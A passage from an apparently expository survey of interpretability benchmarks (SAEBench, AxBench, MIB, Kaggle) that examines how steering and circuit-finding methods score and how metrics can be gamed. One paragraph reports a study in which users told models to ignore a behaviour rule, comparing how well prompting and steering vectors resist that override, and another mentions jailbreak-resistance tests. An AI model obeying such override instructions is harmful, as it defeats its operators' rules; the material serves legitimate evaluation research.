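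The sparse probing result is harder to dismiss. In one comparison, an autoencoder with completely fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance. They say they are criticizing the metrics, "not a verdict against SAEs", and propose that new autoencoders should clearly outperform these baselines.

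Chanin ran a similar check with two damaged autoencoders. In one he shuffled the latents' directions, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. In the other he randomised all the weights and kept the number of active latents about the same.

| Autoencoder | Sparse probing | Automated interpretability | SCR top-10 | RAVEL |
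|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

The fully random autoencoder did clearly worse on every metric in the table. Its interpretability score was roughly what a judge could get by always answering "no". But shuffling the directions had no effect on sparse probing or automated interpretability, because both use only the latents' activity. It also had no effect on sae-probes, the metric that Chanin found most reliable overall.

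SCR and TPP do depend on the latents' directions, and both scores collapsed when Chanin shuffled those directions. If researchers follow his advice and drop these two metrics, RAVEL will be the only one left of the six he audited that can detect wrong directions. Designers competing on the others could then improve their scores without making the directions more accurate. Yet steering a model with a latent usually means adding the latent's direction to the model's activations.

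## AxBench: steering methods built on the benchmark's own data

Most of SAEBench's reliable metrics don't test the directions that people add to activations when they steer a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tests those directions by steering with them. It compared sparse autoencoders with other ways of making a language model bring a chosen concept into its answers, including prompting it to do so. Prompting worked best, and sparse autoencoders did badly. Some researchers then trained new steering methods on AxBench's data, while others argued that the test had been unfair to autoencoders.

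### How the test works

The concepts come from sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, gives each latent a short label, which a language model wrote after reading texts that activate the latent. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of four layers, two in Google's Gemma 2 2B and two in the larger Gemma 2 9B. Two of the labels are "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

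Most of the competing methods need training examples, which GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote. For each concept, it answered 72 instructions while working the concept into the text, "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". The set also included 72 ordinary answers for contrast. A full set cost less than one cent per concept.

For the test, the researchers steer the model while it answers ten new instructions from the standard AlpacaEval collection. They try 14 steering strengths, choose the one that scores best on five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five. Strength matters because stronger steering makes answers less relevant to the instruction.

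GPT-4o-mini also acts as judge. It gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how relevant it is to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any of the three is zero.

In one example, the instruction was to explain natural selection and the concept was positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. Steering with a latent produced an answer that began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and described evolution as a well-attended event. The judge gave it 1 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, so its overall score was the harmonic mean, 3/(1 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.2. Weak steering with another method produced a sensible explanation that compared evolution to a playground. The judge gave it 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency but 0 for the concept, so its harmonic mean was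 0, although the ordinary average of its scores was 1.

The lowest score above zero is 1, which an answer gets when all three ratings are 1. A method's average is therefore between one and two times its share of non-zero answers. If a method averages 0.165, at least 83.5 per cent of its answers were rated zero on one or more of the three criteria.

The judge is only moderately reliable. AxBench compared its ratings with those of five people, and the two correlated at 0.58. The people agreed with one another about equally well, at 0.57.

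### The January 2025 results

AxBench also tests detection, or how well a method distinguishes texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. A detection score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | What it does | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | puts an instruction about the concept before the question | 0.894 | – |
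| LoReFT | trains small edits to activations at four layers | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | trains small additions to the model's weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent | uses the latent that has the concept as its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
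| Linear probe | trains one direction to detect only | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The AxBench paper also introduced a method, ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for each concept. The further an activation points along the direction, the more strongly the method detects the concept. During training, it averages the strongest detections in a text, adds that amount of the direction to the model's activations, and adjusts the direction to make GPT-4o-mini's example answer more likely. The same direction therefore has to work for both detection and steering. Like RISE among saliency maps, ReFT-r1 did well on the test introduced in the same paper. But it scored lower than prompting, and its creators reported that plainly.

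Detecting a concept turned out to be a poor guide to steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector and one of the worst at steering. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on detection, well above the SAE latents. GPT-4o-mini's examples evidently gave many concepts away by their vocabulary, much as crowd workers' habits gave away answers in GLUE. (For a concept such as "terms related to root", recognising the vocabulary may be all that the task requires.)

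The test favoured sparse autoencoders in one respect, because every concept came from their own list of labels, but those labels could be wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the autoencoders' poor scores. When they instead chose the latent that best separated the training examples, regardless of its label, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Better labels of this kind would not have been enough to improve steering, because they describe when a latent is active, not what it does to the model's output.

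### Methods trained on AxBench

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, May 2025) introduced RePS, a new way to train steering methods. Zhengxuan Wu led both this work and AxBench. RePS uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the target concept and one without. Training adjusts a vector so that adding it to the activations makes the model more likely to give the answer with the concept than the one without. It also trains for the opposite result when the vector's direction is removed from the activations.

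A single vector trained with RePS averaged 0.72 over AxBench's four layers, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1. The same type of vector averaged 0.65 with ordinary training after Wu, Yu and colleagues varied the steering strength at random during training and searched thoroughly for good settings, so the new objective accounts for 0.07 of the roughly 0.18 gain. On the 2B model at layer 10, the RePS vector beat prompting by 0.756 to 0.698, but on Gemma 3 27B it lost by 1.269 to 1.547.

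*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, June 2025) trains a second network to produce steering vectors, instead of training a separate vector for every concept. The network takes a description of the concept and the model's activations on the user's prompt, and generates a vector suited to both. The researchers trained it on about 16,000 AxBench concepts, then tested it on 500 of those concepts with new instructions and on 500 concepts not in the training data. The table gives scores at layer 20.

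| Method | Concepts tested | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | used in training | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS vector | used in training | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | used in training | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | the same concepts | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | new | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | new | 0.762 | 1.091 |

HyperSteer slightly outscored prompting on concepts from its training data, but on new concepts its score fell by 0.13 points with the smaller model and 0.16 with the larger. Prompting scored slightly higher on the new concepts, so they were not harder in general. The drop is not adaptive overfitting, because HyperSteer would have done better on concepts it had trained on even if nobody had looked at a test score. It still scored higher on new concepts than ReFT-r1 did after training on examples of the concepts it was tested on. This is good evidence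 of a real gain, although the new concepts come from the same kind of SAE label as the old ones, and Sun and colleagues note that the quality of those labels limits their method too.

Later researchers also kept AxBench's models and one of its layers. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues chose layer 20 of both Gemma 2 models for their comparison because the developers of HyperSteer and two 2026 methods, FLAS and S-PSR, had all trained and tested there. Using the same layer makes scores easy to compare, but layer 20 is about 77 per cent of the way through the 2B model and only 48 per cent of the way through the 9B model. In the original AxBench results, ReFT-r1 and difference in means both did better at layer 10 of the 2B model than at layer 20, with ReFT-r1 scoring 0.633 at layer 10 and 0.509 at layer 20.

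### The defence of sparse autoencoders

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that respond to something in the input from latents that change the output, and few latents do both well. One latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it had no effect at first, but at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying another latent, which promotes the word "hair", produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

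To find useful latents, Arad and colleagues list the 20 words that each latent's direction most promotes. They then amplify the latent while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". The latent gets a high output score if one of those words becomes very likely. This method requires no examples of the concept and takes a few seconds per latent.

They then repeated AxBench's steering test on the 9B model and dropped latents with low output scores.

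| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At layer 20, the score rose from 0.191 to 0.546. It had already reached 0.293 before any latents were dropped, so selecting latents accounts for about 71 per cent of the increase and differences in the set-up account for the rest. At layer 31, selection accounts for only a quarter of the increase.

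Arad and colleagues used a different judge from AxBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, drew instructions from a different mix of collections, and generated text with less randomness. They also averaged the three ratings over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes it for each answer separately. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Under AxBench's rule, both score 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, and it helps most when a method often fails on one criterion or another, as SAE steering does.

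The competing methods' scores in their comparison, such as 0.630 for ReFT-r1 at layer 20, are copied from AxBench, so they follow the stricter rule. Copied BLEU scores caused the same problem in machine translation.

The averages before and after selection also cover different concepts, because AxBench pairs each concept with one latent and removing a latent removes its concept from the test. Arad and colleagues do not report how many concepts remained at each threshold. In a separate experiment on latents from every layer, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of them, and the threshold used for the 0.546 average is ten times as strict. Output scores also tend to be low in a model's middle layers, which include layer 20 of the 9B model. The result may therefore come from a small fraction of the 500 concepts, and these could be easier than average for every method. A fair comparison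 would score ReFT-r1 and prompting on the same concepts.

The experiment does support using the output score to predict which latents will steer well. That is useful when any of several latents would do, but it doesn't help someone who needs a particular concept whose latent fails the check.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels instead. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, through Gemma 2 9B and looked for latents that were active on most posts with a given tag and on few others. They used these tags, which the forums' users had chosen, as the new labels. They then dropped latents with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. They reported steering scores on AxBench that were close to LoRA's but below prompting's.

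This is better evidence that some latents steer towards what their labels describe. Jørgensen and Hansen guarded against tuning to the test by setting their thresholds on one layer and seven forums and holding out another layer and four forums. But they used forum tags rather than AxBench's 500 concepts, and they tested only latents that had already passed their checks. AxBench measures how well a method can produce a given concept, while the two defences measure how well latents already picked as promising work, so sparse autoencoders can do well in the defences' tests and still fail on AxBench.

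Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting is an unfair comparison, because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. This objection has some force when the aim is to learn whether a latent's direction represents a concept, but little for someone who just wants to change the model's behavior and has no reason to care why prompting works.

### What steering damages

AxBench's score covers two side effects, irrelevant answers and poor fluency. Steering could also make a model worse at arithmetic or easier to trick into giving dangerous help without changing its score. Researchers have since built tests for some of these effects. According to Yang and colleagues, SteeringSafety checks whether steering one safety-related behaviour disturbs others, FaithSteer-BENCH checks how methods hold up when conditions change, and CLaS-Bench covers 32 languages.

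Yang and colleagues introduced a broader suite, SteerScope, and used it to compare 23 methods on 15 metrics. One is AxBench's concept score, and eleven measure side effects, including changes in general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmless requests. The other three measure how well steering works in other languages and how much it depends on the training examples. They combined the side effects by dividing each loss by the metric's full range and taking the average, so a result of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

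Some newer methods beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. The clearest case is A-PSR, which adjusts activations at every layer and learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the model. On the 9B model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with an average side effect of 0.12. But no activation steering method had both a higher concept score and smaller side effects than prompting on either Gemma model.

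The result could have depended on giving all 11 side effects equal weight, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 per cent of them, no method beat prompting on both counts. When they put most of the weight on a few metrics, this was still true in 89 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger.

Some users might still prefer A-PSR to prompting because it puts more of the concept into an answer, despite the damage. Users can also adjust the strength of steering, and at low strengths some methods even improved the model's scores on unrelated tasks.

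Performance in other languages shows more clearly what the newer methods learned. The next table compares results on Gemma 2 2B for English instructions with the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept and relevance columns use the judge's scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Share of overall gain kept |
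|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 66% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 57% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 57% |

The concepts appeared about as strongly in the other languages as in English, but the answers followed the instructions less closely. RePS and HyperSteer, both trained and tested on AxBench's English instructions, lost over 40 per cent of their overall gain. A-PSR lost much less, so training on such data does not always lead to this weakness.

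SteerScope uses the same concepts and the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, as AxBench, and gives the judge nearly the same instructions, so it is not a fully independent check on AxBench. If GPT-4o-mini misjudges whether an answer contains a concept, both benchmarks will contain the error.

### Whether AxBench misdirected the field

AxBench's task is a poor match for safety research, where people mostly want steering to stop a model from lying or giving dangerous help. AxBench instead rewards a model for working a given concept, such as rental equipment, into an answer about something else. Prompting is very good at this, but it has a weakness that AxBench does not test. Wu, Yu and colleagues told models to avoid certain behaviours, then had users instruct them to ignore the rule. On Gemma 3 12B, a RePS vector used in reverse scored 0.870 at suppressing the behaviour, while a prompt placed before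 the user's message scored 0.427. On the 27B model, the scores were 0.734 and 0.275. Larger models follow instructions better, including instructions to break the rules. Developers who looked only at AxBench's main score would have no reason to work on steering's advantage in resisting such instructions.

GPT-4o-mini also wrote the training examples and judged the results. A method could therefore gain points by learning how GPT-4o-mini tends to express a concept, which would make the scores less valid. SteerScope offers a partial test, because DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote its training examples. The newer methods still led on the concept score. On the 2B model, difference in means gained 0.31 points, compared with 0.68 for ReFT-r1, 0.79 for HyperSteer and 0.92 for RePS. Imitating GPT-4o-mini's style therefore can't explain most of their progress, though its biases as a judge could still contribute.

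AxBench improved on earlier evaluations, which had compared only a few methods on small tasks, often without prompting as a baseline. Researchers could go on believing that SAE steering was competitive because nobody had compared it with prompting on hundreds of concepts. Even defenders of SAE steering now accept that a latent chosen by its label usually steers badly, and researchers developed the output score while trying to explain why. Within five months of AxBench's release, RePS had closed about half of the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting.

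Steering research also did not narrow to one design. Yang and colleagues' catalogue has 33 entries, including methods that rotate activations, methods that move them in several small steps, and networks that generate vectors on demand. Only two entries use sparse autoencoders, and both are the versions tested in AxBench. That could be lock-in or a reasonable response to a poor result. The catalogue doesn't show which, and nobody knows what researchers would have built without the benchmark.

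On this evidence, AxBench led to real improvements at a narrow task. The stronger complaint is that its score doesn't measure whether people can inspect a steering method. Wu and colleagues recommended ReFT-r1 partly because it gives people a single direction to inspect, which a prompt does not. HyperSteer beat ReFT-r1 by using a second network, made from a copy of most of the language model, and how that network chooses its vectors is as hard to explain as the model it steers.

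## MIB: ranking methods that find circuits

AxBench tests whether a method can change what a language model writes, while circuit researchers study which parts of the model produce its answer. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which appeared in April 2025, has one track that compares methods for finding those parts and another that compares methods for finding where a model stores a particular piece of information.

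### One much-studied sentence

Much circuit research has used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

The task is convenient because even small language models do it well, the answer is a single word, and changing one name changes the right answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit for the task by hand in GPT-2 small. Other researchers could then check whether automatic methods found the same components. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders call this circuit the most studied in language models.

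To test a circuit, a researcher first runs the model on a changed sentence, in which Mary gives the apple and the right answer is "John", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the original sentence, but replaces the activations of every component outside the circuit with the saved ones, which carry information that points to "John". If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is enough to produce that answer despite this conflicting information.

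### Faithfulness, CPR and CMD

A language model gives every possible next word a number, called a logit, and turns these numbers into probabilities. Let m be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The faithfulness of a circuit is

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m(nothing) is the value when every component has its activation from the changed sentence. Suppose m is 4 for the intact model, −4 when the researcher keeps nothing, and 2 for the circuit. Then f = (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75.

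Faithfulness can exceed 1 because models also contain components that make the right answer less likely. A circuit that leaves them out may favor "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does.

A method entered in MIB ranks all of a model's components, or the connections between them. The benchmark's software uses the ranking to build circuits of nine sizes, from the top 0.1 per cent to the top half, and plots f against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

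The two scores can favour different circuits. Here are two invented rankings, measured at five sizes for simplicity:

| Share of the model kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Ranking B | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.38 | 0.63 |

For ranking A, CPR is 0.25 × (0 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 0.5), with the two end points given half weight. CMD uses the distances from 1 instead, which gives 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.2) for A and 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5) for B. B therefore scores better on CPR, while A scores better on CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) suggests using CPR to find components that help a model do a task well, and CMD to explain what the model actually does, including unwanted behaviour.

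Both scores measure circuit size on a linear scale, so large circuits dominate them. Six of the nine sizes are 5 per cent of the model or less, but that range covers only a twentieth of the axis. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75, because f must rise from roughly 0 to 1 between half the model and all of it.

### Safeguards

Mueller and colleagues warn against "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", where researchers keep raising scores on one kind of example without learning whether their methods work on others. They therefore used four tasks. Two of them, identifying indirect objects and doing two-digit arithmetic, were already popular. The other two use multiple-choice questions, a format few circuit researchers had studied. One asks about the colour of an object described in the question, and the other covers school science. The models range from GPT-2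 small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues left out any model that got less than 75 per cent right on a task.

Researchers upload their circuits to a leaderboard, which computes official scores on private test sets. The private indirect object sentences use names and objects that are absent from the public data, so a circuit that worked only for names in the public data would do badly. Most private sets have about 600 to 1,200 examples, which makes adaptive overfitting unlikely after a few submissions. The colour questions are an exception, with only 50.

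A fifth model comes from InterpBench, a collection of small networks whose makers trained known circuits into them.

### The 2025 contest

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, ran a contest on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods.

Connections can be ranked exactly by swapping in each one's activation from the changed sentence and measuring how much m falls, but this takes a separate run for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of m. EAP-IG refines this by applying integrated gradients, the saliency method, to the steps between the two sentences.

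Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods by averaging the rankings from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and a slower method that learns which connections to keep. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, recalculated the EAP-IG scores on random resamples of the training data and discarded connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections.

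| Method (CPR / CMD) | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen 2.5, indirect object | Qwen 2.5, colour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (baseline) | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Mondorf: combined rankings | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Nikankin: stable connections | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Brunello: whole paths | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / – |

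Mondorf and colleagues submitted results for only three pairings of model and task, and combining rankings gave the best CPR in all three. The baseline's CMD was already close to zero, so there was little room to improve. Nikankin and colleagues covered nearly every pairing and usually matched or slightly beat the baseline on CMD, but they did worse on Llama's colour questions, scoring 0.45 against the baseline's 0.14.

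A CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 can't come from the same circuits. If faithfulness averages 2.43 over all sizes, its average distance from 1 must be at least 1.43. Researchers build separate circuits for each score. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes how they rank connections by signed effect for CPR, so that harmful ones come last, and by absolute effect for CMD. Nikankin and colleagues also tuned a different selection procedure for each score. A single leaderboard entry can therefore combine scores from two different circuits for the same task.

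The model with a known circuit should help show which answers are right. The five baseline methods scored between 0.71 and 0.81 at picking out its true connections, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking. The version of EAP-IG in the table above scored lowest of the five, although it had some of the best CMD scores on ordinary models. One artificial model is weak evidence, but it gives a reason to doubt that a low CMD means a method has found the right connections. None of the contest entries has a score on this model.

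### Training on the benchmark's own curve

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took first place on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. At each training step, the method picks a circuit size at random and keeps roughly that many of the top-ranked components. It replaces the activations of the other components with those from the changed sentence, then adjusts the ranking to increase m.

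Training samples every circuit size with equal probability, so it maximises the average of m over all sizes. CPR is the same average on a different scale, so the method trains almost directly on the benchmark's score, much as some saliency researchers trained on the insertion and deletion metrics.

A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1, so at least 4.6 of the 5.6 points must come from circuits that favor the right answer more strongly than the model does. This is not adaptive overfitting, since the score comes from the private test set. Hiding the test data doesn't prevent it, because leaving out components that oppose the right answer raises CPR on unfamiliar names too. Whether leaving them out is a fault depends on what the circuit is for. If the goal is to understand how the model works, those components are part of the explanation.

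Arora and colleagues point out this flaw themselves, as well as the excessive weight on large circuits. They propose another score, compactness, which considers only whether the right answer stays ahead of the wrong one and measures circuit size on a logarithmic scale. Their method beat integrated gradients on compactness for some kinds of component and was close behind for others. When they made small circuits more common during training, it beat integrated gradients on compactness, but its CPR fell somewhat. They also extended MIB to smaller components, such as single neurons and sparse autoencoder latents, and added eight tasks, though only for Llama.

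A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) used MIB's public test data to rescore the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released. Most of the circuits' lead in CPR came from faithfulness above 1. Across 12 model-task pairs, their CMD averaged about 0.92, worse than the roughly 0.75 expected from a random ranking. A rival method by Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged about 0.24.

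The new method had still made real progress. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also used a score that gives no credit for faithfulness above 1 and more weight to small circuits. On this score, Arora and colleagues' circuits beat theirs on MIB's faithfulness test because they recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes.

CMD does not solve the problem of circuit size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two circuit families on a grammar task. The first works fairly well even at the smallest sizes. The second does nothing until it includes about 1 per cent of the model, and then overshoots. The second scores better on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and on CMD (0.05 to 0.06, where lower is better), while the first does better on the new score (0.76 to 0.59).

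### What happens when a circuit is switched off

MIB's faithfulness test keeps the circuit and disables the rest of the model, so it does not show whether the model depends on the circuit. In GPT-2 small, certain attention heads, components that move information between words, normally copy the right name into the answer. If they are switched off, backup heads take over. In tests by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, switching off the usual heads therefore lowered their effect measure by only 0.14, while switching off the backups lowered it by 0.74. When they held other components fixed to prevent compensation, the usual heads had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

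They therefore added two tests. "Kill" measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the researcher disables the circuit. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to other tasks, because a circuit made of parts that every task depends on would also score well on kill. The table gives averages over 15 model-task pairs, using the score that favours small circuits.

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
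|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Swapping one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Arora and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The three methods score almost the same on faithfulness, but the one that leads MIB scores lower than the others on the other two tests. Each new method does best on the kind of test that matches its training. Arora and colleagues train by disabling everything outside the circuit, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues train by disabling the circuit itself. The old, exact approach of swapping one head at a time, which faster methods try to approximate, did about as well as the newest method. On Llama, it took 97 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 14 to 16 minutes for the method by Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

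This is an early sign of how MIB could narrow research. A developer who looks only at the leaderboard has no reason to work on kill or net. But so far, critics have quickly suggested other tests, and other researchers have not settled on one MIB score. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD, while *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports both MIB scores and outperforms EAP and EAP-IG on both in five of six settings.

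### Scores that depend on how components are removed

A year before MIB, Miller and colleagues had found that small choices in the test can drastically change a circuit's faithfulness score. A researcher can replace an activation with zeros, with its average over many sentences, or with its value on one changed sentence. The replacement can cover a component's whole output or only what it sends along particular connections, at every word or only at some. The hand-made circuit for the indirect object task originally scored 87 per cent, but other reasonable combinations of these choices gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero.

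Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the result. Suppose that for the full model m is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and that for the circuit it is 2 on both. Averaging m across the sentences before dividing gives 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (50 + 200)/2, or 125 per cent.

The difficulty remains even when the right circuit is known, because which connections belong to it can depend on how they are tested. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny model built to output the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Replacing that information with zeros breaks the model, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. Replacing it with the activation from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same. Three automatic methods had seemed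 to miss part of the known circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it by the same kind of replacement that the methods used.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the way components are removed partly defines the task. Replacing them with zeros tests whether a circuit can both work out that a name should come next and choose the name. Using averages over similar sentences instead preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only the choice of name. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise notes that the choice of replacement can change which circuit a method finds.

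MIB solves part of this problem by pairing every example with a particular changed input, so that all methods are tested in the same way. But this also favours methods that use those changed inputs to search for circuits. On GPT-2's indirect object sentences, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used activations from the changed sentence and 0.29 when it used average activations. The second version may be worse, or it may measure something slightly different. MIB's ranking is therefore reliable only for the version of each task that its changed inputs define.

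### Non-linear mappings

In MIB's second track, researchers look for a causal variable, a piece of information that the model computes on the way to its answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question about colour lists the right answer fourth, so the model answers "D". A researcher may suspect that the model first computes the answer's position and then converts it to a letter. To test this, the researcher takes the part of an activation that supposedly stores the position and replaces it with the same part from a question that lists the right answer second. The test succeeds if the model now answers "B". The score is the share of tests that succeed.

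Information is rarely stored in a single number of an activation, so methods first transform the activation. The best baseline, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation that gathers the information into a few coordinates. The only team in this track, Hirlimann and colleagues, added non-linear steps to DAS. One version passes the features through tanh, a function that maps numbers to between −1 and 1. The other also uses a small neural network during training. The table shows average success rates in per cent. The first three columns are for Llama on RAVEL, the fact-editing test that SAEBench also uses, and the last two are for Qwen 2.5 on the colour questions.

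| Mapping | Continent | Country | Language | Answer letter | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 86 | 78 |
| With tanh | 84 | 70 | 72 | 90 | 78 |
| With a small network | 83 | 70 | 72 | 89 | 81 |

The RAVEL gains of 8 to 12 points are too large to be luck. That test has 1,000 examples, so a success rate of 70 per cent has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The private set of colour questions has only 50 examples, so a rate of 90 per cent has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 points. A four-point lead on the answer letter is a difference of two questions. Testing the methods on the same questions should make the comparison somewhat more precise than this. On an arithmetic variable, whether the model carries a one, the tanh version did no better than DAS.

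A more basic objection is that a flexible enough mapping can succeed whatever the model does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under mild conditions, for any algorithm and any neural network, some mapping aligns the two perfectly. One condition is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible mapping can then identify the input from its activation, compute the variable itself, and produce an activation that leads to the expected answer. The paper's experiments, which included an indirect object identification task, gave nearly perfect scores even for networks with random weights.

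MIB's private test set would not reveal this validity problem, because the learned mappings also worked on unseen examples. Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the mapping to linear functions when researchers have reason to think the model stores the information linearly. Otherwise, they think researchers must weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

The objection applies less clearly to the contest entries than to mappings in general. The tanh version is much less flexible than the one with a small network, yet it did about as well on RAVEL, so extra flexibility can't explain most of the gain. Hirlimann and colleagues also used the small network only in training. But Arad and colleagues, who organised the contest, accept that the contest did not settle whether the model uses the features, and they call for more controls. An obvious one is to fit the same mappings to a model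 with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders.

### A different contest in 2026

BlackboxNLP announced a Reproducibility Challenge for 2026, but not a second MIB contest. The challenge invited researchers to test a published interpretability result against stronger or trivial baselines, on other models and datasets, or with other metrics. They could also remove parts of a method to see which produce its gains. The organisers welcomed negative results, and entries were due at the end of July.

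The workshop also opened a special track for such studies. In its call for papers, BlackboxNLP cites evidence that popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and says such studies are usually hard to publish. Seven of the workshop's eight organisers had co-written the findings of the 2025 contest, and Aaron Mueller, who led the work on MIB, is one of them.

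## Kaggle and Chatbot Arena: hidden test data and limits on submissions

MIB scores circuits on private test sets. Kaggle, a website that has hosted machine learning competitions since 2010, often for prize money, uses the same safeguard on a far larger scale, and its records are evidence of how well hidden test data work in practice. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models, is an example of what can go wrong when competitors see many scores and publish only the best.

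### Kaggle's two leaderboards

Entrants receive the test examples without labels and upload an answer for each. Kaggle secretly splits these examples into a public and a private part. During the contest, a leaderboard shows each team's score on the public part. When the contest ends, Kaggle reveals the scores on the private part, which decide the winners. Kaggle also limits how many entries a team can submit each day.

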